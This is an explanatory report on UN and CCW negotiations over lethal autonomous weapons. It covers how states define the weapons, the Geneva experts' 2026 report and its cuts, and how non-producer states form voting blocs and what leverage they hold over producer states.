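# Voting blocs of non-producer states and their leverage over military AI arms control

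## Autonomous weapons and the bodies that negotiate about them

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. UN documents usually call it a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), and campaigners call it a killer robot. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. A few states, the producer states, develop or make them, or plan to. Most states have no such programme, and every year large majorities of them ask for binding rules on the states that do.

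### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ little at their core. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive describes a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war, uses nearly the same wording. Both definitions leave open the meaning of "select", and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no agreed meaning for it. The American wording may change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the government had not published one by late September, according to the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

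The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Harpy's crew chooses a type of target, enemy air-defence radars, and an area to search. The drone flies there, compares the signals it detects with a stored profile, and dives at a radar that matches, without anyone having approved that particular radar. An anti-radiation missile that a pilot fires at one known radar homes on the same kind of signal, but most delegations in Geneva leave it out of the definition of autonomous weapons because the pilot picked the target before launch.

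Software that proposes targets to a person is much harder to classify. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which does this, to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Lawyers call such software a decision-support system, and it is usually not considered a weapon, because it applies no force. But if an officer has a few seconds for each proposal, sees none of the underlying evidence and approves nearly everything, the software's choice determines who is attacked almost as fully as the Harpy's does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the two technologies together partly because both change people's role in decisions to use force.

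The definition of autonomous weapons being negotiated in Geneva excludes systems whose targets an officer approves in a hurry. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without "intervention by a human operator" during those steps. Clicking to approve a target counts as an intervention, and the draft sets no minimum for how much thought the operator must give the decision. A proposed requirement that people review targets chosen by AI would have addressed this problem more directly, but the United States and Russia forced its removal in September 2026, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

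States also disagree about how many weapons the definition should cover, as disputes over two words show. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore wanted "identify" in the definition beside "select" because they feared a looser definition would cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting already includes identifying, and that the extra word could narrow the definition too much. "Identify" stayed in. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because it might exclude weapons that only wound people or destroy buildings. The experts kept the word but added that a system does not fall outside the definition merely because it can be used without killing. Bruun and her colleagues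 attribute these disputes to vested interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover. That seems right, since states would be unlikely to argue for ten years over wording that didn't affect their weapons.

On 4 September 2026, the day the group finished its work, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first is that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The second is that a system falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, but not if they have only set a category. The Harpy therefore meets the definition. A drone that an officer sends against a vehicle from a software-made list, three seconds after the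 vehicle appeared on the list, probably falls outside it, even if both weapons run the same recognition algorithm. Sari objects to the emphasis on verbs, arguing that people always do part of the selecting, if only by fixing the category. He would base the definition on how the work is divided between operator and machine.

### Binding rules, declarations and the two tiers

States could regulate autonomous weapons through a legally binding treaty or a protocol attached to one. A state that joins has a legal duty to the other parties to comply, and they can accuse it of a breach. A state that stays out has no obligations under the agreement. States could also adopt a declaration or code of conduct, which is a statement of policy, not a legal commitment. Governments can sign one quickly, often without parliamentary approval, and can abandon it by ignoring it.

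The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, show how weakly such texts bind states. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the declaration of the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and those that declined did not have to withdraw from anything.

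The Geneva experts' mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments negotiate the content before deciding whether it would bind them. It also let them agree to wording they did not regard as creating new obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the final report but stated for the record that every "must" in it only restates a state's existing duties, and that the work should never become the basis of a treaty.

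Most states that want new rules favour prohibiting only those autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully, and restricting all the others. Forty-two states called this two-tier approach "widely supported" in a joint paper to the CCW (2025), the weapons convention under which the experts meet. The draft of December 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. For the rest, it recommends that states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. It also recommends that states be able to switch a system off in time and prevent it from substantially changing its own mission through learning during use.

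Most of the prohibitions repeat what the law of war already forbids for any weapon. The new content is in the restrictions, which the draft words with "should", and this helps explain why the last disputes were about those clauses. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the language that Russia, the United States and others had weakened by the final version, including the references to predictability, reliability and traceability. France nevertheless read the adopted report as confirming both tiers.

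### Three places to make rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It consists of general provisions and five protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. A rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally be added as a sixth protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a proposal at several stages. The experts must agree on a report. Then a meeting of the parties, such as the Review Conference held about every five years, must agree to open negotiations, and the negotiators must agree on a text. After that, each government decides for itself whether to join. The experts spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on their report alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz 2026), a paper for the Finnish Institute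 of International Affairs, identifies this procedure as the reason individual great powers can block decisions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reports that the Review Conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate after Russia rejected the word.

Yet most states, including many that want a treaty, have so far preferred to keep the talks within the convention. The reason comes up repeatedly in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting on 8 September 2026. India valued the convention because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but still warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

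All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Drafts on disarmament go first to its First Committee, where every member also sits, and then to the full Assembly. Resolutions pass by a majority of those voting for or against, or by two thirds on questions that the UN Charter ranks as important, and no state has a veto. The Assembly can tell the UN secretariat to write a report or organise a meeting, but it can only recommend, not require, that a government give up a weapon. Its December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6, called on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations".

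The Assembly can also cover more than the CCW talks, which deal mainly with the law of armed conflict. It ordered two days of consultations, held in New York in May 2025 and attended by 96 states, where delegates could discuss police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Some small states have a practical reason to prefer New York, because every UN member has a mission there but not all have one in Geneva.

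Willing states can also call their own conference, invite others who share their aim, adopt rules of procedure that let a majority decide, and write a treaty and open it for signature. The bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) were negotiated this way after the established forums had stalled. States that stay out cannot veto such a treaty, but it does not bind them. Each forum has a drawback for states that want rules, because producers take part in the CCW but can block agreement there, can carry on after losing a vote in the Assembly, and need not attend a conference of the willing.

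### Who makes the weapons

There is no official register of autonomous weapons producers, and the list depends on the definition. Sari's paper, which the Exeter Centre for International Law published in August 2026, names systems from five countries. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships since 1980, searches, tracks and fires without an operator's input during the engagement, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The Netherlands makes a similar gun, the Goalkeeper, and Germany makes a land-based system, MANTIS. Israel makes the Harpy and the related Harop. Türkiye makes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone that, according to a UN panel of experts, hunted retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020. The panel credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability but did not make clear how much of the target selection the drone did itself.

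The war between Russia and Ukraine has since given both countries reason to automate. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), a SIPRI researcher calls autonomous weapons a battlefield reality in that war. Analysts usually also count China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the developers, though there is less public evidence about what their systems do without human help.

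Governments have tolerated Phalanx and similar systems for more than forty years. These weapons shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft, mostly where there are few civilians. The worry is instead about weapons that search for vehicles or people on land. Not all producers resist new rules, and Germany was among the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate.

### The argument over new law

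The main case for new law is that humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, places duties on people and states but does not settle how much control a person must keep when a machine picks the target. Austria argued at the September meeting that unless governments agree on a common standard, each will set its own, and the law's protection will weaken.

The main argument against further restrictions is that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, forbids those that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and holds commanders responsible whatever they use. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for them, that autonomous weapons might reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

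The underlying disagreement is over whether existing law requires human control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that it does, if only implicitly. The United States regards control and judgement as useful ways of complying with the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves. This is hard to settle from the treaty texts, as one rule shows. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. When a Harpy is launched, nobody knows which object it will hit. The ICRC suggests that the operator must nonetheless finish verifying before launch. Sari concludes that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the actual object and so continues after launch.

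Careful readers disagree about what one article of Additional Protocol I requires here, which is a fair argument for written clarification. It is a weaker argument for a treaty in particular, and states content with the present law propose further expert talks on how it applies. But the existing rules are not the same for every state, since neither Türkiye, which makes such weapons, nor the United States is a party to the protocol.

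Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is similarly divided between the few companies that build it, chiefly in the United States and China, and everyone else. In both fields, the non-producer states are numerous and, on paper, largely agree. Their agreement gives them leverage only if it changes the consequences of refusing for the producers, so that the producers do something they would otherwise not do.

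## Which states are non-producers, and when they act together

Nobody knows exactly how many states lack a programme, because there is no official register of producers. An older Human Rights Watch survey of investors in these weapons adds Australia to the eleven producers already named, making twelve. Even if there were twice that many, about 170 of the 193 UN members would have no programme.

*The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, lists twelve states that have declared their opposition to a binding treaty: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven of them are also among the twelve listed producers. The other five, Belarus, Estonia, Japan, North Korea and Poland, are not listed as producers. The remaining producers,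 China, Germany, the Netherlands, Türkiye and Ukraine, had not declared against a treaty.

The guide lists 129 of 195 countries as in favour and 54 as undecided. At most five of the undecided are on the list of producers, so nearly fifty states with no known programme had taken no position, far more than were opposed.

### Importing weapons and voting for resolutions

A state may own autonomous weapons without making any. New Zealand's two frigates carry the American Phalanx gun, yet the country has backed a treaty since 2021, as UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reported at the time. The two-tier approach would allow New Zealand to do both, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea could probably meet the proposed limits on targets, area and duration. Armies that buy drones to hunt for vehicles or people on land would have more trouble meeting those limits.

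A yes vote in the General Assembly commits a government to very little. The 2025 resolution did not order further consultations, and Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, called it "a modest approach". The 2026 resolution won 163 votes, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But 130 states have backed a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), so at least 33 governments voted yes without having backed one.

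### Hard cases

Pakistan is one of the earliest advocates of a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots, it was calling for a pre-emptive ban by 2018. In 2023 it submitted a *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. Pakistan also has direct experience of the weapons. In a 2025 statement, it said that one nuclear-armed state had already used "autonomous loitering munitions" against another, evidently meaning India's attacks on Pakistan that May.

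Some Pakistanis draw a different lesson from the same threat. Khan, writing for a Pakistani think tank, argues that if Pakistan joined a treaty alone, it would recreate the division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", and that Pakistan should not be among the states that lack autonomous weapons. A treaty that also bound India would largely meet his objection, which may be one reason Pakistan insists on rules made within the UN. Whether Pakistan is a non-producer depends on plans it does not publish.

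Türkiye is a producer of attack drones, but its public statements once sounded like those of the treaty's supporters. It said at the UN in 2022 that weapons without meaningful human control were "undesirable", and *The Political Landscape* cites this as a sign of support for international regulation. By September 2026 it was calling its opposition to a treaty consistent. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' report should limit its research and industry, or oblige it to share source code or training data.

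China is a producer that favours a treaty under certain conditions. The guide quotes it as calling a treaty framework "the appropriate means" of regulation, but only after states agree on a definition, and only for "fully autonomous" weapons. Perhaps few of the weapons that armies now use fit that description. After the experts agreed on a working definition in September 2026, China spoke in favour of new rules in general but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which any opponent could refuse.

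South Korea is easier to classify, since it invests heavily in the weapons and opposes a treaty. But it also helped start the REAIM summits on military AI, so it objects to binding rules but not to all rules. At the September meeting, it argued that every major state had to take part in the process.

Brazil has a large arms industry, but Human Rights Watch did not name it among the investors. It leads the joint statements in favour of negotiations and told the September meeting that merely continuing the discussion was "not an acceptable outcome". Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the states that joined Brazil's 2025 paper include some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and others that would suffer most from their spread. Germany is among the signatories, so the coalition consists mostly of non-producers but includes a few producers.

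Ukraine produces and imports these weapons and is also a target of them. It is not on the guide's list of opponents. Exposure to these weapons is the usual reason for wanting limits on them, but for a country at war with a producer, that exposure is also a reason to build them.

### What the published counts measure

Published totals of the states that want rules range from 47 to 163, because each total records a different act.

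| Count | When | What a state did to be included |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | 2026 | Voted for the General Assembly's resolution |
| 130 | Cumulative, to September 2026 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported negotiating a binding instrument, or was open to it, at the Review Conference |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | September 2026 | Supported moving to negotiations on the basis of the experts' draft |
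| 47 | September 2026 | Joined Brazil's joint statement |

The counts of 130, 98 and 76 come from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, so the people who compiled them want the numbers to be high. But the team publishes each state's position, so a government can object if it is on the wrong list.

The 130 states have said in general terms that they favour binding rules. To be counted, they did not have to say where to negotiate them, on what text, or what the rules should forbid. The number grew quickly from the 66 states that UNA-UK reported in December 2021 to 129 in April 2025, then almost stopped growing. By then, most governments willing to endorse the idea had done so.

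The 76 states made a more specific commitment by accepting a particular text as the starting point for talks. Automated Decision Research counted 46 such states at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined at the experts' March session, and four more in September. Some of the 76 have never endorsed a binding instrument, so the group is not a subset of the 130. A government can want to negotiate on the draft but prefer a code of conduct as the outcome. The 76 supported earlier versions of the draft, before the last session weakened it.

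Campaigners give the number of CCW parties separately because 70 is a majority of the convention's 128, and under Article 8 a majority can call a negotiating conference. But a government that called the draft a good basis for talks "within the CCW" has not promised to use this route over the objections of Russia and the United States.

The figure of 98 dates from the middle of the Review Conference and comes from the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is weaker than the campaign's title suggests. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), likewise gives a figure of around 100 nations. Being open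 to negotiations can mean very little. In September, for example, France said that a new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

The number of opponents is also uncertain. The campaign's director puts it at about a dozen in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, but Türkiye's record suggests that some other states would join them if a treaty came close.

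### How the coalition formed

In 2018 the African Group, which has 54 members, called for urgent negotiations and described letting machines make life-and-death decisions as "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant". In the same year Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a treaty to ensure human control over the critical functions of weapons. In 2019 Indonesia spoke for the 125 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, which is made up mostly of developing countries. In such groups one delegation can speak for dozens of governments, including some that have never developed their own policy.

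A smaller group of states then began to organise across regions. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, traces the General Assembly's work to a 2022 joint statement supported by 70 states (*Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, 2026). In 2023 Austria introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons with Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland.

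Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone also sought support in their own regions while they sponsored the resolution in New York. In February 2023 more than 30 countries met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. The Philippines hosted 26 Indo-Pacific states and six observers in Manila later that year. In April 2024 Sierra Leone held a conference for the West African bloc ECOWAS, which issued a similar call, the Freetown Communiqué. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration in September 2023.

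Statements led by Brazil brought the effort back to Geneva. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the experts' draft. By November the same text, now a working paper, had 44 sponsors, and an updated version had 47 in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland said that it and Norway had coordinated the latest statement with Brazil. Algeria delivered a parallel statement for the African parties to the convention, which also called the draft a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Together, Brazil's 47 states and the African parties made up most of the majority that Ireland then claimed.

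According to Jurist, seven states led the push for a binding protocol at the Review Conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All but Panama had sponsored the 2023 resolution. None of the seven is in Africa or Asia.

The ICRC gives the coalition legal arguments and some of its wording. Kiribati, for example, uses the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and supports its views on what a treaty should restrict. The ICRC favours the two-tier approach and tells governments, as it argues in one paper, that clear rules would save developers from costly redesigns. The precedent it usually cites is the protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, and it reminded states of this before the Review Conference (ICRC, 2026). In August 2026, its president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for negotiations and described the experts'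 work as "an ideal basis" for them.

Stop Killer Robots advises governments on tactics. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) set out what they should do at each meeting from August to November and how to use Article 8 if consensus failed. The campaign wants more than the draft offered, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It considered one year enough to negotiate a treaty.

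Russia has tried to limit what non-governmental organisations may do. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, it accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that these organisations would keep to their fields of expertise and make no accusations against states, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Why these states want rules

Most supporters are more likely to be attacked with autonomous weapons than to own them. Kmentt argues that these weapons, unlike weapons of mass destruction, will be fairly cheap and spread easily. A small country may not be able to stop its neighbours or armed groups on its own territory from buying them. States included this concern in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which warns of proliferation to "unauthorised recipients and non-State actors" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024).

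The resolution also warns of an arms race and of a lower threshold for conflict. The Philippines made the same point in 2024. Pakistan argues more specifically that AI shortens decision-making so much that it leaves no time for diplomacy, especially in regions with unresolved disputes. Countries without these weapons have a particular interest in preventing a race, because it would force them to buy from producers or fall further behind.

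Many governments also object on moral grounds. Indonesia told the First Committee in 2022 that "machines should not kill people". A government without a programme gives up nothing by making such statements, but the African Group has held to its position for eight years, even after the subject stopped being new.

Non-producers are also motivated by their standing in the UN. The Philippines said in September that the great military powers should not be the main ones discussing autonomous weapons, because the issue concerns everyone. Kmentt describes the resolutions as a way to "democratize" the debate. Small states have a vote at the UN, so they have reason to keep the subject there whatever the prospects of a treaty. This helps explain why resolutions attract more support than any particular proposal for negotiations.

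### What divides them

Alliances explain some of the differences but not all. Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom are US allies that oppose a treaty, but Belgium and Norway are also US allies and have helped lead the push for one. Estonia and Poland border Russia, which may matter more to them than Washington's view. Germany signed Brazil's 2025 paper, but in September 2026 it asked for work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not call for negotiations.

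If weapons suppliers stay outside a treaty, an importing state that joins might have to give up equipment that its rivals can still buy. Singapore, which also wants binding rules, openly raised a related objection at the September meeting, saying that a treaty without the states that develop and operate the weapons would hardly be effective. The treaty's promoters reply that ten years of discussion have not brought those states in.

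Non-producers that want to build weapons later could break with the coalition. India, itself a producer, has called a treaty premature and worries that it would widen the "technology gap" between states, an argument likely to appeal to countries that want their own arms industry. India also told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies. Khan's case against joining a treaty alone rests on a similar fear of permanent inferiority. A government may want limits today and still refuse any that would bind it before it has caught up.

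Supporters also disagree about what to ban. CARICOM, Fiji, Kiribati and Sri Lanka want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but the experts' draft contains no such ban. France and several other states prefer to regulate weapons by how predictable and controllable they are. Many of these differences are missing from the public debate. According to SIPRI (2025), governments weigh nuanced considerations at home but seldom raise them in international meetings, so the debate falsely appears to be a choice for or against a treaty.

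### Who takes the floor

The countries that form large majorities do little of the speaking. Automated Decision Research counted 49 countries that spoke at the experts' session of March 2026, for themselves or for a group. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil, each with at least ten interventions. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, five had not declared a position and eight, nearly a third, did not support one. Only about 6 percent of all countries are declared opponents. None of the most active speakers it names is African.

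By the last morning of the final session, 53 states had spoken on their own behalf. Only Russia, the United States and South Korea, which all oppose a treaty, spoke ten or more times. When the convention's parties discussed the result four days later, South Africa was the only African state to speak. The General Assembly's New York consultations in May 2025 drew many more states, 96 in total, including some that had no delegation at the Geneva talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025).

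Algeria put the African parties' view on record in a statement, but drafting also requires delegates in the room who can respond to a proposed change within hours. After the final session, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

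## What a majority can win where every state has a veto

Governments that favour a treaty on autonomous weapons outnumber its declared opponents roughly ten to one. But they cannot outvote anyone in the CCW, because every decision needs the consent of all 128 parties. They have to persuade the least willing party or give it reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

### Why the least willing state sets the limit

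A government joins a consensus only if it likes the decision at least as much as the result of blocking it. Blocking usually leaves existing law unchanged, so a government content with that law loses nothing by refusing and will accept only texts that require little of it. Supporters of new rules have the same veto, but it does them little good because blocking a weak text also leaves the law unchanged.

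Refusing to agree becomes risky for a state if the supporters might make a treaty elsewhere. Such a treaty would not bind a state that stayed out, but it could still make customers, suppliers and allies less willing to deal with that state.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a blocking state values the absence of new rules at 0, a weak text agreed in the CCW at −1, and a strong treaty made without it at −2. If it refuses the weak text, the others conclude the strong treaty with probability p, and otherwise nothing changes, so its expected value is −2p. Accepting gives it −1, which is better only when p is above 50 percent. A state that puts the chance at 30 percent expects to lose 0.6 by refusing, so it blocks the text. At 70 percent it expects to lose 1.4, so it accepts.

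The threshold is the blocker's loss from the weak text divided by its loss from the outside treaty, so supporters can lower it by weakening their proposal. A text that causes the blocker a loss of only 0.2 passes once p exceeds 10 percent. Consensus texts will therefore tend to be weak when an outside treaty is unlikely, and a text that causes the blocker no loss can pass without the threat of one.

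The example also assumes that accepting the weak text ends the effort to make the strong one. If supporters would go on to make the strong treaty anyway, the blocker has no reason to accept the weak text. With these numbers, accepting is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the outside treaty by more than 50 percentage points. The blocker must therefore believe that the supporters will leave if it refuses and stay if it agrees. Where several states object, each makes its own estimate, and the text has to be acceptable to the one that takes the threat least seriously.

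A state that blocks agreement can also offer more talks instead of a text. It gives up almost nothing by talking, and while the talks last, supporters have a reason not to start negotiations elsewhere.

### From discussion to a draft, 2013 to 2026

The CCW's parties began in 2013 by telling the chair of their annual meeting to call an informal gathering of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's running summary of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists three such gatherings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the GGE, and the parties have slightly expanded its task every few years since.

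| Decided in | Task | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions raised by the technology | 2014, repeated in 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations | From 2017, renewed yearly |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | 2022 |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature | 2024 to 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | 2027 and 2028 |

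The parties first agreed on substance in 2019, when they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The parties also agreed that any measures they took should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles did not require any government to cancel or change a weapon, so the producers gave up nothing by accepting them and did not need to be threatened into agreeing.

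The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first real test of the majority's strength. Many of the 66 states that by then backed a binding instrument wanted a mandate to negotiate one. According to a United Nations (2022) report, the conference decided only that the group's work "is to continue, to strengthen the Convention". The supporters had no process under way in another forum, and the General Assembly had never adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, so an opponent had little reason to think they might negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

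Over the next two years the supporters built an alternative through the joint statement of 70 states and the regional conferences. On 1 November 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted its first resolution on the subject. Two weeks later the CCW's parties told the group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument, a decision that the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) restates. The group's Dutch chair noted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The parties also asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could.

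The timing fits the idea that pressure in New York moved opponents in Geneva, but it does not prove this, because the words "without prejudging its nature" meant that opponents of a treaty conceded little.

At the second session of 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into one draft, the rolling text. According to his account in a United Nations transcript, it moved delegations away from political positions and towards legal, military and technical questions. But the GGE on LAWS worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That condition allows a delegation to take back an early concession if others do not make theirs, and it also allows any delegation to reopen any sentence on the last evening.

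The convention's political meetings contributed little in the meantime. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that by March 2026 Belgium was warning delegations not to go on a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026, and what they cut

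The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do, and confirms that humanitarian law applies to such weapons and prohibits those that cannot comply with it. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, and explains how people can exercise them. States are also to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, from design to use, in a way that lets people understand how the system works and what effects to expect. The last part deals with responsibility and accountability.

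The word order in "control and human judgment" may matter because "human" need not apply to "control". The draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the chair, the United States and Türkiye all used the newer order in September. Italy said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". France still took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, while Türkiye said that the phrase does not require constant direct human control. Both countries could join the consensus because the wording allowed either reading.

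The clearest loss was a ban on making and trading autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The December draft provided that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" them. In August the ICRC (2026) listed this paragraph among the prohibitions at the centre of the draft. On 3 September the chair deleted it because no wording suited everyone. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, whereas "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

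Non-producers had a particular interest in that paragraph because it was the draft's only prohibition aimed at the supply of weapons rather than their use. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address the transfer of autonomous weapons or their diversion to other users.

The same transcript shows that supporters of stronger rules firmly opposed further cuts, with little effect. Switzerland and Austria called the revised draft of 3 September a minimum. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package, and Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable". Over the next day and a half, a few delegations obtained more cuts, including the removal of a requirement, opposed by the United States and Russia, that people review targets chosen by AI. Switzerland, Brazil and Austria then joined the consensus on the shorter text.

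The majority had good reason to accept the report, because blocking it would have sent them to the Review Conference with no agreed text after three years of work. Their opponents could foresee this, and so had no reason to treat the majority's stated minimum as a real one. Russia or the United States could refuse more credibly, because failure would have left them with the law they preferred.

Four days later, delegations described what was missing. France listed legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and the practical side of accountability. Panama listed ethical considerations and guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. The United States agreed that the group had not settled when and how states should review modified systems, but attributed this to a lack of time. The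 December draft had included all of these subjects in some form.

Some supporters had reasons to tolerate the cuts. France and Portugal pointed out that the experts were not negotiating a treaty, so a weak sentence bound nobody and a deleted one could return later. The chair said the same of the paragraph on manufacture. But that paragraph would face the same vetoes in any later CCW negotiation.

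The definition is the most valuable thing the supporters won. The United States acknowledged that the group had long failed to agree on one, and China had made its support for a treaty conditional on such an agreement. Opponents can no longer argue that nobody knows what a treaty would cover. The report describes the definition as open to later change, but negotiators in any forum could now start from wording that every party to the CCW, including all the main opponents, has accepted.

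### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The second recommendation left the main dispute unresolved. At the preparatory meeting on 8 September, Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland said that merely extending the existing mandate would not match the urgency of the subject. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and said that taking the subject to another body would be counterproductive. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions.

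To discourage failure, Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days a year if the parties would not agree to negotiate. It also wanted to explore Article 8, under which a majority can call a negotiating conference, a route Stop Killer Robots (2026) had recommended. A majority could then start negotiations despite a veto, but a single state might still be able to block the result, because such a conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

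On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under a plan led by Ireland, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) says that the Guardian reported the plan on 6 November and that Britain had not backed the Irish statement. The United States largely wanted to leave controls to individual states.

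#### The dispute over procedure

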